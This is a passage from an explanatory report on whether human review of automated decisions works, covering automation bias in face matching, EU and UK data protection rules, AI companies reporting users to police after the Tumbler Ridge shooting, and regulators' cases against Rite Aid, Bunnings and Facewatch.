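Officers also struggled when they worked with software. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015), a program searched a large database of passport photographs and listed possible matches. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and officers who used the system daily did no better than students. A guard should make fewer errors, because checking one pair is easier than choosing from a list, but his pairs are still hard because the software sends him only people who look like someone on the watchlist.

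In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) tested how seeing a computer's verdict affects people's judgments. In the study, 129 members of the public saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds. After each pair disappeared, participants said whether the faces belonged to the same person, saw the verdict of a simulated face-matching system, and answered again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

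Participants were right 65.3% of the time alone and 78.9% of the time with the system's help. They would have done better by copying it every time, because they rejected many more of its correct verdicts than its wrong ones. In 138 of the 774 answers about pairs that the system got wrong, participants switched from a right answer to the system's wrong one. On those pairs, they changed a third of the answers they had called guesses to match the system's verdict, but only 6.7% of those they had called definite.

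More time helped a little, though less when people had the system's help. Unaided accuracy was about 63% with two seconds and 68% with ten, while accuracy with the system's help was 77.6% and 79.8%. The system's errors seemed to reduce accuracy more when people had less time, but it made only two errors at each speed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Unlike these participants, a guard in a shop can also look again at the woman in front of him.

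A reviewer may also miss a larger share of the software's errors as it improves. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes an experiment by Papesh and Goldinger in which people missed 25% of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, but nearly 50% when only a tenth were. If a guard's alerts followed the same pattern, he would miss 12 or 13 errors in every 100 alerts when 50 were wrong, and about five when ten were wrong. He would stop fewer innocent people with the better system, but would catch only about half of its errors.

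### What happens with other kinds of AI advice?

Automation bias means following a computer's wrong advice or failing to look beyond it. It is not universal. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with one from the general public on an identification task. In both groups, people dropped their own answer for a wrong one from the AI less than 10% of the time. The experiment did not measure what people miss because a system fails to alert them, which is a risk for anyone who watches only the footage that a security robot's software passes on.

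The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggested labels. People were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work or when they had a favourable view of AI.

Many such experiments use people with little reason to care about the outcome. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine of 13 studies. Five of those nine had recruited online workers to judge things in which they had no stake or expertise, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. In the seven studies where experts did realistic versions of their own work, four found no automation bias and three found only weak evidence of it. These results are encouraging for an experienced fraud investigator who reviews a courier's delivery records, but less so for a guard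 who has to match faces, because even passport officers are bad at this and it is part of their job.

A reviewer's freedom to disagree helps only if the reviewer has good reasons for disagreeing. Judges, for example, have both expertise and authority. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in courts, reports that judges in one trial followed a risk score's recommendations about 70% of the time, so they evidently felt free to disagree. Some judges did better than the algorithm, but disagreeing did not always improve the result, and the review also discusses evidence that racial bias may explain some departures from the algorithm's advice.

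### Can human review make things worse?

Ben Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argues that the policies assume, without evidence, that people can do this, and that the policies make faulty systems appear safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise have had to defend, and when the tool harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

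Green was writing about governments, but private owners are also tempted to blame the people who check the system's decisions. Sainsbury's, for example, blamed its staff for approaching the wrong shoppers. Even if the staff did make the mistake, a human check that often fails is a fault in the whole system.

One reply is that badly designed review is no argument against review itself. A person can notice things the software wasn't built to consider, such as a twin sister or a customer having a seizure. People and software can also work well together if they judge separately. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* cites an earlier study that combined independent judgements from people and algorithms with nearly perfect accuracy. Hua and colleagues cite similar research in which combined judgements were more accurate than those of either people or software alone.

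Green's proposal allows for this reply. He wants agencies to justify their use of an algorithm, and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, before the public approves it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the burden of proof. Green seems right to place it on whoever wants to use the system, because the people subject to it can't run the tests. Requiring public approval would be excessive for a shop's cameras, but a regulator could reasonably ask a supermarket chain how many false matches its guards catch.

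### When does a decision count as automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

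Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives companies a reason to add a reviewer. If a person makes the decision, the article's right to contest it does not apply. A brief but genuine check could therefore leave someone like Ruth with fewer rights than no check, although she could still ask for her data and have errors corrected.

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) dealt with one way of avoiding the rule. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA what information it held about her. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret. It also argued that the lenders made the decisions, not SCHUFA.

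The CJEU ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not have explained it.

A shopper on a shared watchlist is in a similar position. The shop that ejects her doesn't have the original witness statement, and the supplier can say that the shop decided. If shops in the EU ejected nearly everyone a supplier flagged, SCHUFA would support treating the alert as the decision. But the score in that case was fully automated, so a supplier whose analysts really check each match could argue that its system is different. The shopper would also have to show that the alert affected her significantly, which would be easier if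 it kept her out of every supermarket in town than if it only cut short one visit.

Courts can also examine what the reviewers do. Uber drivers lost their accounts over alleged fraud, and in 2021 a lower court in Amsterdam accepted that people had made those decisions. EU Law Analysis (2021) describes Uber's explanation that an "Operational Risk team" decided whether to end a driver's access.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal was less easily satisfied, finding that Uber had not shown that its reviewers' work was much more than "a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary of the case, the reviewers worked in Kraków and never spoke to the drivers. The court could find no case in which they had contacted a driver after a temporary block and had a conversation before deciding. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection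 rights* (2023) adds that the court did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain its decisions.

The court ruled the same day in a case about Ola, another ride-hailing company, whose drivers wanted to know about its "fraud probability score" and how it allocated journeys. The court treated both the scoring and the allocation as automated decisions, even though neither dismissed anyone by itself.

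These rulings make it risky for a company to rely on an organisation chart to show that people decide. It also needs records of what those people looked at and when they disagreed with the software. As Uber's recent fine shows, there can also be a dispute over whether anyone was involved at all. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber deactivated drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. Uber has appealed, and it told Reuters that its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

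### What did Britain change?

Britain kept its own version of Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*. The new rules apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

A company in Britain may now let software alone make most significant decisions. It must tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. If Amina, the courier accused of stealing three meals, worked in London, her app could lock her out before anyone looked at her case. She could then ask for a person to review it, but she would earn nothing from the app while she waited. Under the EU's Platform Work Directive, a person would have to make the decision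 to lock her out.

The stricter rule still applies to sensitive data, which includes the biometric data that face matching uses to identify people. Software alone may not make a significant decision from such data unless the person explicitly consents, or unless a contract or the law provides a basis and there is a substantial public interest. If a ban counts as a significant decision, a supermarket that wanted a gate to lock Ruth out automatically would have to fit one of these exceptions. It might argue that preventing theft is a substantial public interest. If no exception applies, a guard must take a real part in the decision.

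The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a token reviewer should not count. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* explains that someone must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. But ministers can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations declaring that certain kinds of involvement are or are not meaningful. A future government could use this power to accept a minimal check, or to rule one out. The *ADM impact assessment* (2026) from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, reports evidence that organisations already apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

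### The guard with a phone

Ruth's guard had seconds to look because she was already on her way to the bread. Nobody had set him a deadline, but an alert about a thief is less useful once the thief is several aisles away. He could easily have walked over and looked at Ruth again before speaking.

He had two pictures and a similarity score, which he could easily mistake for the chance that Ruth was the thief. He had nothing to help him judge whether the woman on the watchlist had stolen the gin. His skill at matching faces is unknown but probably average. American regulators accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of failing to train the staff who acted on its alerts, but even a trained guard might be no better at it than the passport officers were.

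The guard had the authority to dismiss the alert, but he may not have been able to do so safely. If he dismisses an alert and the woman leaves with more gin, his manager can see that he had a warning, whereas the manager may never find out if he ejects an innocent customer. A guard who wants to keep his job therefore has a reason to agree with the software even when he is unsure, and people who are unsure are already the most likely to follow it.

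The chain could fix some of this. It could have him decide whether the two faces match before he sees the software's confidence score. It could tell him that he may ask Ruth a polite question, and that nobody will discipline him for an honest mistake in a customer's favour. It could also require a second person to check any match barely above the threshold before anyone approaches the customer.

The chain could also test whether the reviewer catches false alerts. Volunteers who resemble people on the watchlist could walk through the shop while the system sends him alerts that the chain knows are wrong. If he approves nearly all of them, the chain should stop telling customers that a person makes the decision.

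## What changes when a company enforces for the state or reports people to the police?

The guard who ordered Ruth out of the supermarket could do little more than end her visit. If the alert had also gone to the police, the same false match could have led to her arrest.

Companies take part in public law enforcement in several ways. A government can require a company to look for lawbreakers, which is delegated enforcement. A company can choose to tell the police about someone, as some AI companies do with users who seem dangerous. Or a company and the police can run a system together, as Facewatch plans to do. Who should answer for a mistake depends partly on who decided to suspect the person.

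### When the state requires a company to enforce

*The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) uses the term "enforcer-firm" for a large company that a regulator requires to police other businesses. Regulators have long relied on auditors to do this, but a company pays its own auditor and can hire a more lenient one. An enforcer-firm is usually a customer of the business it checks, so it can threaten to buy from another business instead.

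In one of Van Loo's examples, an outside call centre for the credit card issuer Capital One sold customers with low credit scores extra products that were supposed to protect their payments. Capital One had supplied an acceptable script, but some of the centre's staff departed from it and told people the products were free. Customers paid about $140 million for them over two years.

In 2012 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, made Capital One pay a $25 million penalty rather than pursuing the call centre, as it could have done. It forbade Capital One to recover the money from anyone else, and required it to inspect its contractors on site and keep the right to drop any that broke the rules. Citibank later went further and reviewed recordings of its telemarketers' calls. But the telemarketers knew which calls it would review, and used a misleading script on the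 others. Having a monitoring system did not satisfy the regulator, and Citibank had to pay $35 million.

Van Loo expects enforcer-firms to be most effective when they already know a lot about the business they check and when that business would be hurt by losing them as a customer. They also have the staff to do the checking. Goldman Sachs employed about 950 people in compliance in 2016, while the CFPB had 416 to examine Goldman and many other large banks. But a company may monitor others only for show. One firm's representative reassured a telemarketer that the firm's written reprimands were "so nobody can say that I never told them lol". Van Loo could not say whether enforcer-firms reduce violations, because nobody had tested this. For comparison, one study found that more frequent government inspections cut factory pollution by about 3%.

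Van Loo is less optimistic about accountability. Freedom of information law doesn't cover an enforcer-firm's decisions, and American courts rarely treat such companies as state actors. Customers can leave, but few switch banks over how their bank supervises a call centre. Van Loo therefore wants regulators to oversee how these companies supervise others. The CFPB told credit reporting agencies that they were supervising their data suppliers poorly, and two years later it found improvements.

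Van Loo studied companies that police other companies, and his main worry is that they will do too little. A company that polices individuals may do too much if it is penalized for missing offenders but not for accusing innocent people. American banks, for example, must report customers' suspicious transactions to the government. Federal law forbids a bank to tell the customer about the report, with good reason, since a money launderer who knew about it would move the money. The law also protects the bank from being sued over the report, so a customer who is wrongly reported gets no explanation or compensation from the bank. The bank still answers to its regulator, but the regulator is more likely to complain about missing reports than mistaken ones.

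### What OpenAI knew about the Tumbler Ridge shooter

In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems detected the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who later became the suspect in a mass shooting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). She had written about gun violence. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited by Fortune (2026). No regulator had ordered OpenAI to report her. The company banned the account but did not contact the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent" plan for serious physical harm. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* adds that she opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her.

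On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, by then 18, shot her mother and stepbrother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five students aged 12 and 13 at her former school before killing herself. About 25 other people were injured.

OpenAI had responded as owners usually do, by excluding the user. A ban may be enough when a user is sending spam, but it does nothing to protect people outside the service, and in this case it didn't keep her off the service either.

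Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune reports that a group of employees debated a referral and decided against it. British Columbia, which sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in September, alleges that safety staff recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) explains that the province relies on whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*. If the province is right, better training for reviewers would not have helped.

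By 26 February, OpenAI had said that under its recently changed policy it would have sent Van Rootselaar's messages to the police, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026). The company also promised further steps to meet the Canadian government's concerns. Altman apologised to the town in April. David Eby, the province's premier, described the apology as necessary but "grossly insufficient" and has called for a national threshold for when AI companies must report.

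Outsiders could not easily check OpenAI's account of its decision. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, complained that the company had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI had some reason for caution, because chat logs can contain private information about other people. But nobody can judge whether a threat looked credible without reading the chat. A federal judge has since refused to keep the conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions.

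### Should AI companies have a duty to warn?

In December, OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss the lawsuits over the shooting. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) describes the company's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn" of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI added that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI argue that the chatbot did not encourage her, but they help less on the duty to warn because they suggest that the software kept detecting a problem.

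The psychotherapist's duty comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient, but he killed her after they let him go. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist in this position must take reasonable care to protect the person in danger. The case supports a duty to act but also shows that telling the police may not be enough. Nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented an attack eight months later.

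A therapist has met the patient and is trained to assess danger. An AI company usually has only text, which could come from someone planning a murder or someone writing a crime novel. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning attacks. The software flags 90 of them, along with one in 10,000 of the other users, or about 10,000 people. The company's staff read the flagged conversations. If they dismiss 99% of the harmless ones and pass on 81 of the 90 real plans, the police get 181 reports, 100 of them about harmless people. If the staff dismiss only 90% of the harmless ones, the police get the same 81 real plans and about 1,000 reports about harmless people.

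There seems to be no well-documented case yet of a company wrongly reporting a chatbot user for planning violence, but Google made a similar mistake with photographs. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police searched his account and concluded that he had committed no crime. Kashmir Hill reported in the *New York Times* in 2022 that the investigator could not reach him, because he had lost his email address and phone number along with the account. Google refused to restore the account even after the police had cleared him.

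If courts hold AI companies liable for attacks they failed to report, but not for false reports, the companies will have good reason to report anyone they have doubts about. People who need help with violent thoughts may then stop mentioning them to chatbots, so the chatbots would no longer recommend that they see a professional.

A narrow duty to report still seems reasonable. It could apply when a trained employee has read the conversation and believes that the user is likely to seriously hurt someone. One advantage of Eby's national threshold is that a legislature, rather than each company, would decide how much suspicion is enough. The law could also require companies to record their reasons and publish how many of their reports the police found baseless, though the police would first have to share those findings with them.

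Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act already requires companies that host users' content to inform the authorities when they learn of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety. But it is unclear how far the Act covers private conversations with a chatbot.

### Facewatch's plans for the police

Facewatch announced in the summer of 2026 that it would add police alerts to its shop cameras. When a camera matched someone in Facewatch's most serious category of offenders, the system would notify the police in an average of four seconds, according to *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts* (Salivio, 2026). The same platform would handle shops' incident reports and prepare evidence for the police.

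Tests of the platform, called Facewatch Live, began on 23 October. According to SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026), it combines incident reports, camera footage and witness statements into case files and submits them to participating forces. It can also share data with Opal, a national police intelligence unit. Facewatch would not say which forces were taking part, or how many, and none has been publicly named. Leicestershire Police worked with Facewatch on an earlier online form for reporting shoplifting, according to Professional Security, but that doesn't show it has joined the new platform. It is unclear whether the four-second alerts have started.

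The case files address the underreporting of retail crime. The College of Policing's *Auror*, which describes a similar reporting system, cites estimates that shops report only 3% to 5% of it. A proper file could help the police act against someone who keeps attacking staff. It might even help someone a shop has wrongly accused, because an officer could ask for the till receipts. The College rates Auror as "untested", although it is already in use.

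The instant alerts are harder to justify. A case file concerns an alleged incident, and a detective can take time over it. An alert means only that a person has walked into a shop. Charlie Whelton of the campaign group Liberty pointed out that this is not illegal even for someone a shop has caught stealing before, Biometric Update reports. Officers who rushed to the shop might find the person just shopping. The alert would be more useful if the police already wanted to arrest the person, or if the person had a history of threatening staff with weapons.

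Facewatch promises that a person checks each alert it sends to shops. If a person also checks each police alert, that person has less than four seconds on average to do so. In the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues, people who saw each pair of faces for two to ten seconds often followed the computer's wrong answers.

Staff at the shop where the police arrive may not know much about the accusation either. Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, said that retailers who manage the data themselves miss more than half of all alerts, because those alerts come from incidents in other shops. An officer who asked the manager what Ruth was supposed to have done might learn only what was on the manager's phone.

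Information can also flow from the police to Facewatch. SmarterArticles describes a 2022 legal complaint alleging that forces with formal agreements could add people to Facewatch's list. If they still can, a force could choose a target, upload the person's face, and wait for a camera owned by a shop to find them.

### When does a company's search become the government's?

In the United States, the Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal agents. The Supreme Court held that the agents needed no warrant to look again at what the employees had already seen. Police generally need a warrant to search further than the private party did.

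This exception doesn't apply if the company was acting as the government's agent. Many courts ask whether the government knew about the search and went along with it, and whether the company meant to help law enforcement or had purposes of its own. The government can be responsible for a search it didn't order. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules allowed but didn't require railway companies to carry out certain drug tests. The Supreme Court still applied the Fourth Amendment, because the government had removed legal barriers to the tests and made clear that it wanted them done and wanted access to the results.

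*United States v. Miller* (2020) applied these ideas to automated scanning. Google's software matched two files attached to a user's emails to the digital fingerprints of known child abuse images, and Google reported them. A federal appeals court held that Google had not acted as the government's agent. The law required Google to report such images if it found them, but not to look for them, and Google had its own business reasons for keeping them off its service. The court also held that a detective had not needed a warrant to open the files, because the match made it virtually certain what he would see.

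Another appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), holding that an officer needed a warrant to open four files that Google's software had flagged in Luke Wilson's email. No Google employee had looked at the files, so the officer learned more by opening them than Google had known.

A chatbot company's classifier gives a less certain result than either of these matches, because it estimates whether new writing is dangerous instead of recognising a known file. Under the reasoning in *Wilson*, the police would probably need a warrant to read a conversation that only software had flagged. If an employee had already read it, the police could more easily argue that they were only repeating a private search. An employee's check may protect users from false reports while letting the police read more without a warrant.

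If the police uploaded faces to an American version of Facewatch and asked for alerts, a defendant could cite *Skinner* and argue that the shop was working for the police. But a court might decide that looking at someone's face in a shop is not a search, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the shop was working for the police.

### How European law treats the transfer

European data protection law regulates both the company that sends the information and the police force that receives it. The company needs a legal ground to disclose personal data. Under the GDPR's introductory text, reporting a possible crime to the authorities in an individual case can be a legitimate interest. A company would find it harder to justify a permanent feed of alerts this way. The GDPR also has stricter rules for biometric data and data about criminal offences, so a supplier of face matching needs a stronger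 justification than a general wish to help the police. Once a force receives the data, separate rules for law enforcement require it to use the data only for a proper purpose and only as far as necessary.

Britain has similar rules but has made disclosure easier. Since February 2026, a company that needs to process personal data to prevent or detect crime has not had to weigh that purpose against the person's interests. It still needs a further legal ground to use biometric data. British law also lets a company keep a disclosure secret if telling the person would be likely to prejudice an investigation. Secrecy makes sense when a suspect might flee, but it can also prevent an innocent person from correcting a false report before officers act on it.

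This approach gives Ruth more than the Fourth Amendment would, because she could complain about Facewatch and the police separately. But the two follow different rules, which may benefit the police. The Home Office announced in November that a new law would let the police use face matching only when officers believe wanted people could be in the area. A supermarket's cameras scan everyone who enters, every day, for people other shops have accused. A police force that accepts the alerts can learn where those people are without meeting the condition for using its own cameras.

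The planned watchdog could ask a court to stop a police force from using face matching if the force breaks the rules. Its power over a force that receives alerts from a company may depend on whether receiving an alert counts as using the technology. If it does not, the separate code for businesses could fill the gap, provided it covers what they send to the police.

### Is it enough that the police must verify?

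The police have always acted on information from people who don't have to follow police rules. A shopkeeper who recognises a robber can call them without a warrant. On one view, an alert from Facewatch or OpenAI is just another tip. Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, similarly defended the police's own cameras by arguing that a "real police officer" makes the final decision.

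This argument has considerable merit. An alert doesn't give an officer the power to arrest anyone. Unlike the guard, an officer who acted against Ruth would need proper grounds to arrest her, and she could complain about the officer to bodies outside the force. She might well be better off if nobody could throw her out until the police came.

But the police can usually check only after they have started to treat someone as a suspect. Officers who expect a violent offender may detain Ruth in front of her neighbours while they find out who she is. Her identity card would show that she isn't the gin thief, but an identity check wouldn't help Danielle Horan, whom a shop wrongly accused of stealing toilet rolls, because the alert would have identified her correctly.

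Police forces also have to follow their own rules. In Big Brother Watch's *Surveillance firm Facewatch can send your photo directly to police* (2026), the group's director, Silkie Carlo, says the data protection regulator investigated the Metropolitan Police's use of a similar system. She says the regulator found that officers had used the system without authorisation or oversight and had unlawfully shared three children's personal information.

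An alert also differs from an ordinary tip because it comes from an organised system. A shopkeeper who calls the police is making one decision about one incident. Facewatch sent 55,462 alerts to shops in May 2026. If one in a hundred went to the police, they would receive about 550 a month under an arrangement made in advance. A force that agrees to this can set conditions, as the CFPB did for Capital One. It could accept alerts only about people it could lawfully put on its own watchlist, and publish the agreement so that people know it is taking part. It could also require Facewatch to delete any entry that officers find is wrong and notify every shop that received it. Otherwise the police might clear someone, as they cleared the father in San Francisco, and the company could go on treating that person as a suspect.

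## What have regulators ordered?

A regulator can order a shop to delete its watchlist or switch off its cameras, while a police force that distrusts the shop's alerts can only refuse to take them. Investigations in three countries ended very differently. The American regulator banned a pharmacy chain from using face matching for five years, the Australian regulator lost its main argument on appeal, and the British regulator found several breaches but took no action.

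### Rite Aid's false matches

From at least 2012 until 2020, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face matching in hundreds of American shops, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law. Employees uploaded images of people they suspected of crimes, often blurry stills or phone photos, and the company told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". The watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. For most of them, an alert came with instructions to approach them, ask them to leave, and call the police if they refused.

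Rite Aid did not tell customers about the system and instructed employees not to reveal it. Reuters exposed the system in July 2020, and the company told the news agency it had switched the cameras off. The FTC filed its complaint in December 2023.

The complaint alleges thousands of false matches. In one five-day period the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single picture to over 130 shops between New York and Seattle. Counting the alerts for each picture would have shown that something was wrong, without anyone comparing faces. Another picture, which staff in the Bronx uploaded in May 2020, set off more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them around Los Angeles. That was nearly 5% of all the system's alerts in that time, so it must have sent more than 20,000.

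Employees who believed these alerts followed customers around, searched them, accused them in front of their children and sent them away without their prescriptions. According to the complaint, about 80% of Rite Aid's shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the shops with face matching were in areas where they were not. This placement would have led to more false accusations against Black, Asian and Latino customers even if the system had been equally accurate for everyone. The FTC also found that false matches were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian communities.

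Rite Aid never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software, even though the supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification. Training materials barely mentioned false matches. The company later bought software that let employees report a "bad match". Rite Aid required them to do so but did not check that they did, so it had no reliable record of how often its staff had confronted the wrong person.

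The settlement banned Rite Aid for five years from using face matching for security. The company had to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms developed from them. Before using another biometric security system, the company would have to test it. It would then have to give written notice to everyone it listed or acted against, answer complaints in writing, and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. Under those terms, Ruth would have received an explanation without having to work out whom to ask.

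The order now has almost no practical effect. Rite Aid had stopped using the cameras three years before it settled, and it was already in bankruptcy when it did. It closed its last shops in October 2025, after a second bankruptcy. The order did not bind any other chain, although a careful one might use it as a checklist. It also does not establish that the allegations were true, because Rite Aid disputed them and no court ruled on them.

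### How Bunnings won on the main point

Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, used face matching in its shops in Victoria and New South Wales between November 2018 and November 2021. Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial* reports 62 shops, while KWM's *Proceed with caution! Privacy lessons from Bunnings & Privacy Commissioner* reports 63, which may include a shop from an early pilot. The system compared every customer's face with a list of people Bunnings knew or reasonably suspected had committed violence, serious theft or refund fraud. If it found no match, it deleted the customer's data within about four milliseconds.

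The consumer group Choice revealed in 2022 that Bunnings and two other chains were using face matching, and all three stopped. The privacy commissioner, Carly Kind, then investigated. In a decision dated 29 October 2024, she found that Bunnings had collected people's biometric data without consent. Her office, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, published the decision on 19 November. Its *Bunnings breached Australians’ privacy with facial recognition tool* estimates that the cameras had captured hundreds of thousands of people. Kind ordered Bunnings not to repeat the practice and to publish a statement about it, but she did not fine the company.

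Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which considered the case afresh and ruled on 4 February 2026. Australian law normally requires consent for collecting biometric data, but makes exceptions where a company reasonably believes the collection is necessary to deal with unlawful activity or a serious threat to safety. As KWM explains, Bunnings had to prove only that it had reasonable grounds for believing face matching was necessary, not that it actually was.

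The tribunal's definition of the problem also helped Bunnings. The commissioner wanted to judge the cameras against all crime in the shops, including crimes by first-time offenders, whom no watchlist can catch. The tribunal accepted Bunnings' narrower definition, repeat offending by known people, which made a watchlist look more suitable.

The tribunal then considered whether the system worked, whether a less intrusive measure would have been enough, and whether the intrusion was proportionate. Bunnings' shops are huge, have several entrances and sell axes. The tribunal accepted that no other security measure could identify repeat offenders in the same way, and it counted the rapid deletion of other customers' data in Bunnings' favour. KWM reports that the tribunal treated the large number of matches and alerts as evidence that the system worked. That is weak evidence on its own, because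 Rite Aid's system also produced many alerts, but Bunnings also had evidence that theft had fallen significantly.

The tribunal upheld the rest of the commissioner's findings. One entry sign had mentioned video surveillance that "may include facial recognition", and a privacy poster had not mentioned facial recognition. Bunnings had never formally assessed the privacy risks in writing. It argued that describing the system in its privacy policy would have warned offenders, but the tribunal thought a warning might deter them.

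None of these findings concerned a customer whom Bunnings had wrongly accused, so the ruling is a poor guide to how an Australian tribunal would treat a system that made as many false matches as Rite Aid's.

The commissioner did not appeal. The OAIC told retailers to treat the decision as "a useful case study, rather than a green light", and later in 2026 it revised its guidance. Retailers can now see more clearly how the exceptions to consent work, but they must still assess each planned use separately. The next test is Kmart's challenge to a similar finding about its use of face matching against refund fraud. The OAIC expects hearings in early 2027. Kmart may find it harder to rely on staff safety, since refund fraud is less threatening to staff than armed violence.

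Parliament could still change the test. In 2023 the government promised a rule requiring any use of personal information to be fair and reasonable, but LSJ, a legal journal, reported after the Bunnings ruling that the government had not yet introduced it. Such a rule might shift the focus from what a system's owner believed to how the system treats people.

### Why Facewatch escaped punishment

The British regulator, the ICO, sensibly investigated a supplier, Facewatch, because a change to its shared watchlist would affect every shop that used it. In February 2022 the ICO told Facewatch that it had failed to balance its own and its customers' interests against the rights of the people it scanned. The closing letter from the ICO (2023) cites eight provisions or principles, including those on biometric data, data about alleged crimes, how long companies may keep data, and children's rights.

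Big Brother Watch (2023) regards this as vindicating its legal complaint against Facewatch and the Southern Co-op supermarkets, but it filed that complaint in July 2022, five months after the ICO had told Facewatch about the breaches.

Facewatch promised changes, and in March 2023 the ICO closed the case without a fine or an order. The ICO's *Balancing people's privacy rights with the need to prevent crime* (2023) says the changes included focusing on repeat offenders and people who had committed significant offences, keeping vulnerable people off its watchlist, and appointing a data protection officer. The ICO blacked out the fuller list of changes in the letter it released, so outsiders can't check whether Facewatch has made them all.

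Facewatch presented the outcome as a victory. Its banners at events read "ICO Judgement Clears the Way for Facewatch", with the regulator's logo underneath. The ICO asked Facewatch to remove the logo, and in May it added a sentence to its public explanation to make clear that it had not given the company "blanket approval".

In its closing letter, the ICO warned that it would look again if anyone reported further incidents. Shops have wrongly accused people since then, and several of those cases seem to qualify. Danielle Horan was on the watchlist over about £10 worth of toilet rolls, which is hard to reconcile with a list of repeat and significant offenders. *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused* (Shipton, 2026) reports that the ICO asked both B&M and Facewatch for information after Byron Long complained about the shop. Facewatch said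 it had suspended the user who made the false report. Shipton wrote in February 2026, almost ten months after staff ordered Long out, and the ICO does not appear to have announced an outcome since.

By the summer of 2026 the ICO had taken a friendlier tone with retailers. *How data protection law can help protect businesses from crime* (2026) acknowledges a feeling that "data protection law isn't on retailers' side" and sets out to correct it. The accompanying guidance, *Using personal information to protect your business from crime*, allows face matching but sets a "high bar", because the cameras scan everyone. A shop must show that it needs the system and has considered alternatives. It must also assess the risk of identifying the wrong person, decide case by case whom to list, and put up clear signs.

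The same guidance describes a paper notice behind a shop counter about a customer who became violent towards a cashier, and suggests that the shopkeeper review the notice after about three months. Facewatch can keep someone on its list for a year over an alleged theft without violence.

### New Zealand's supermarket trial

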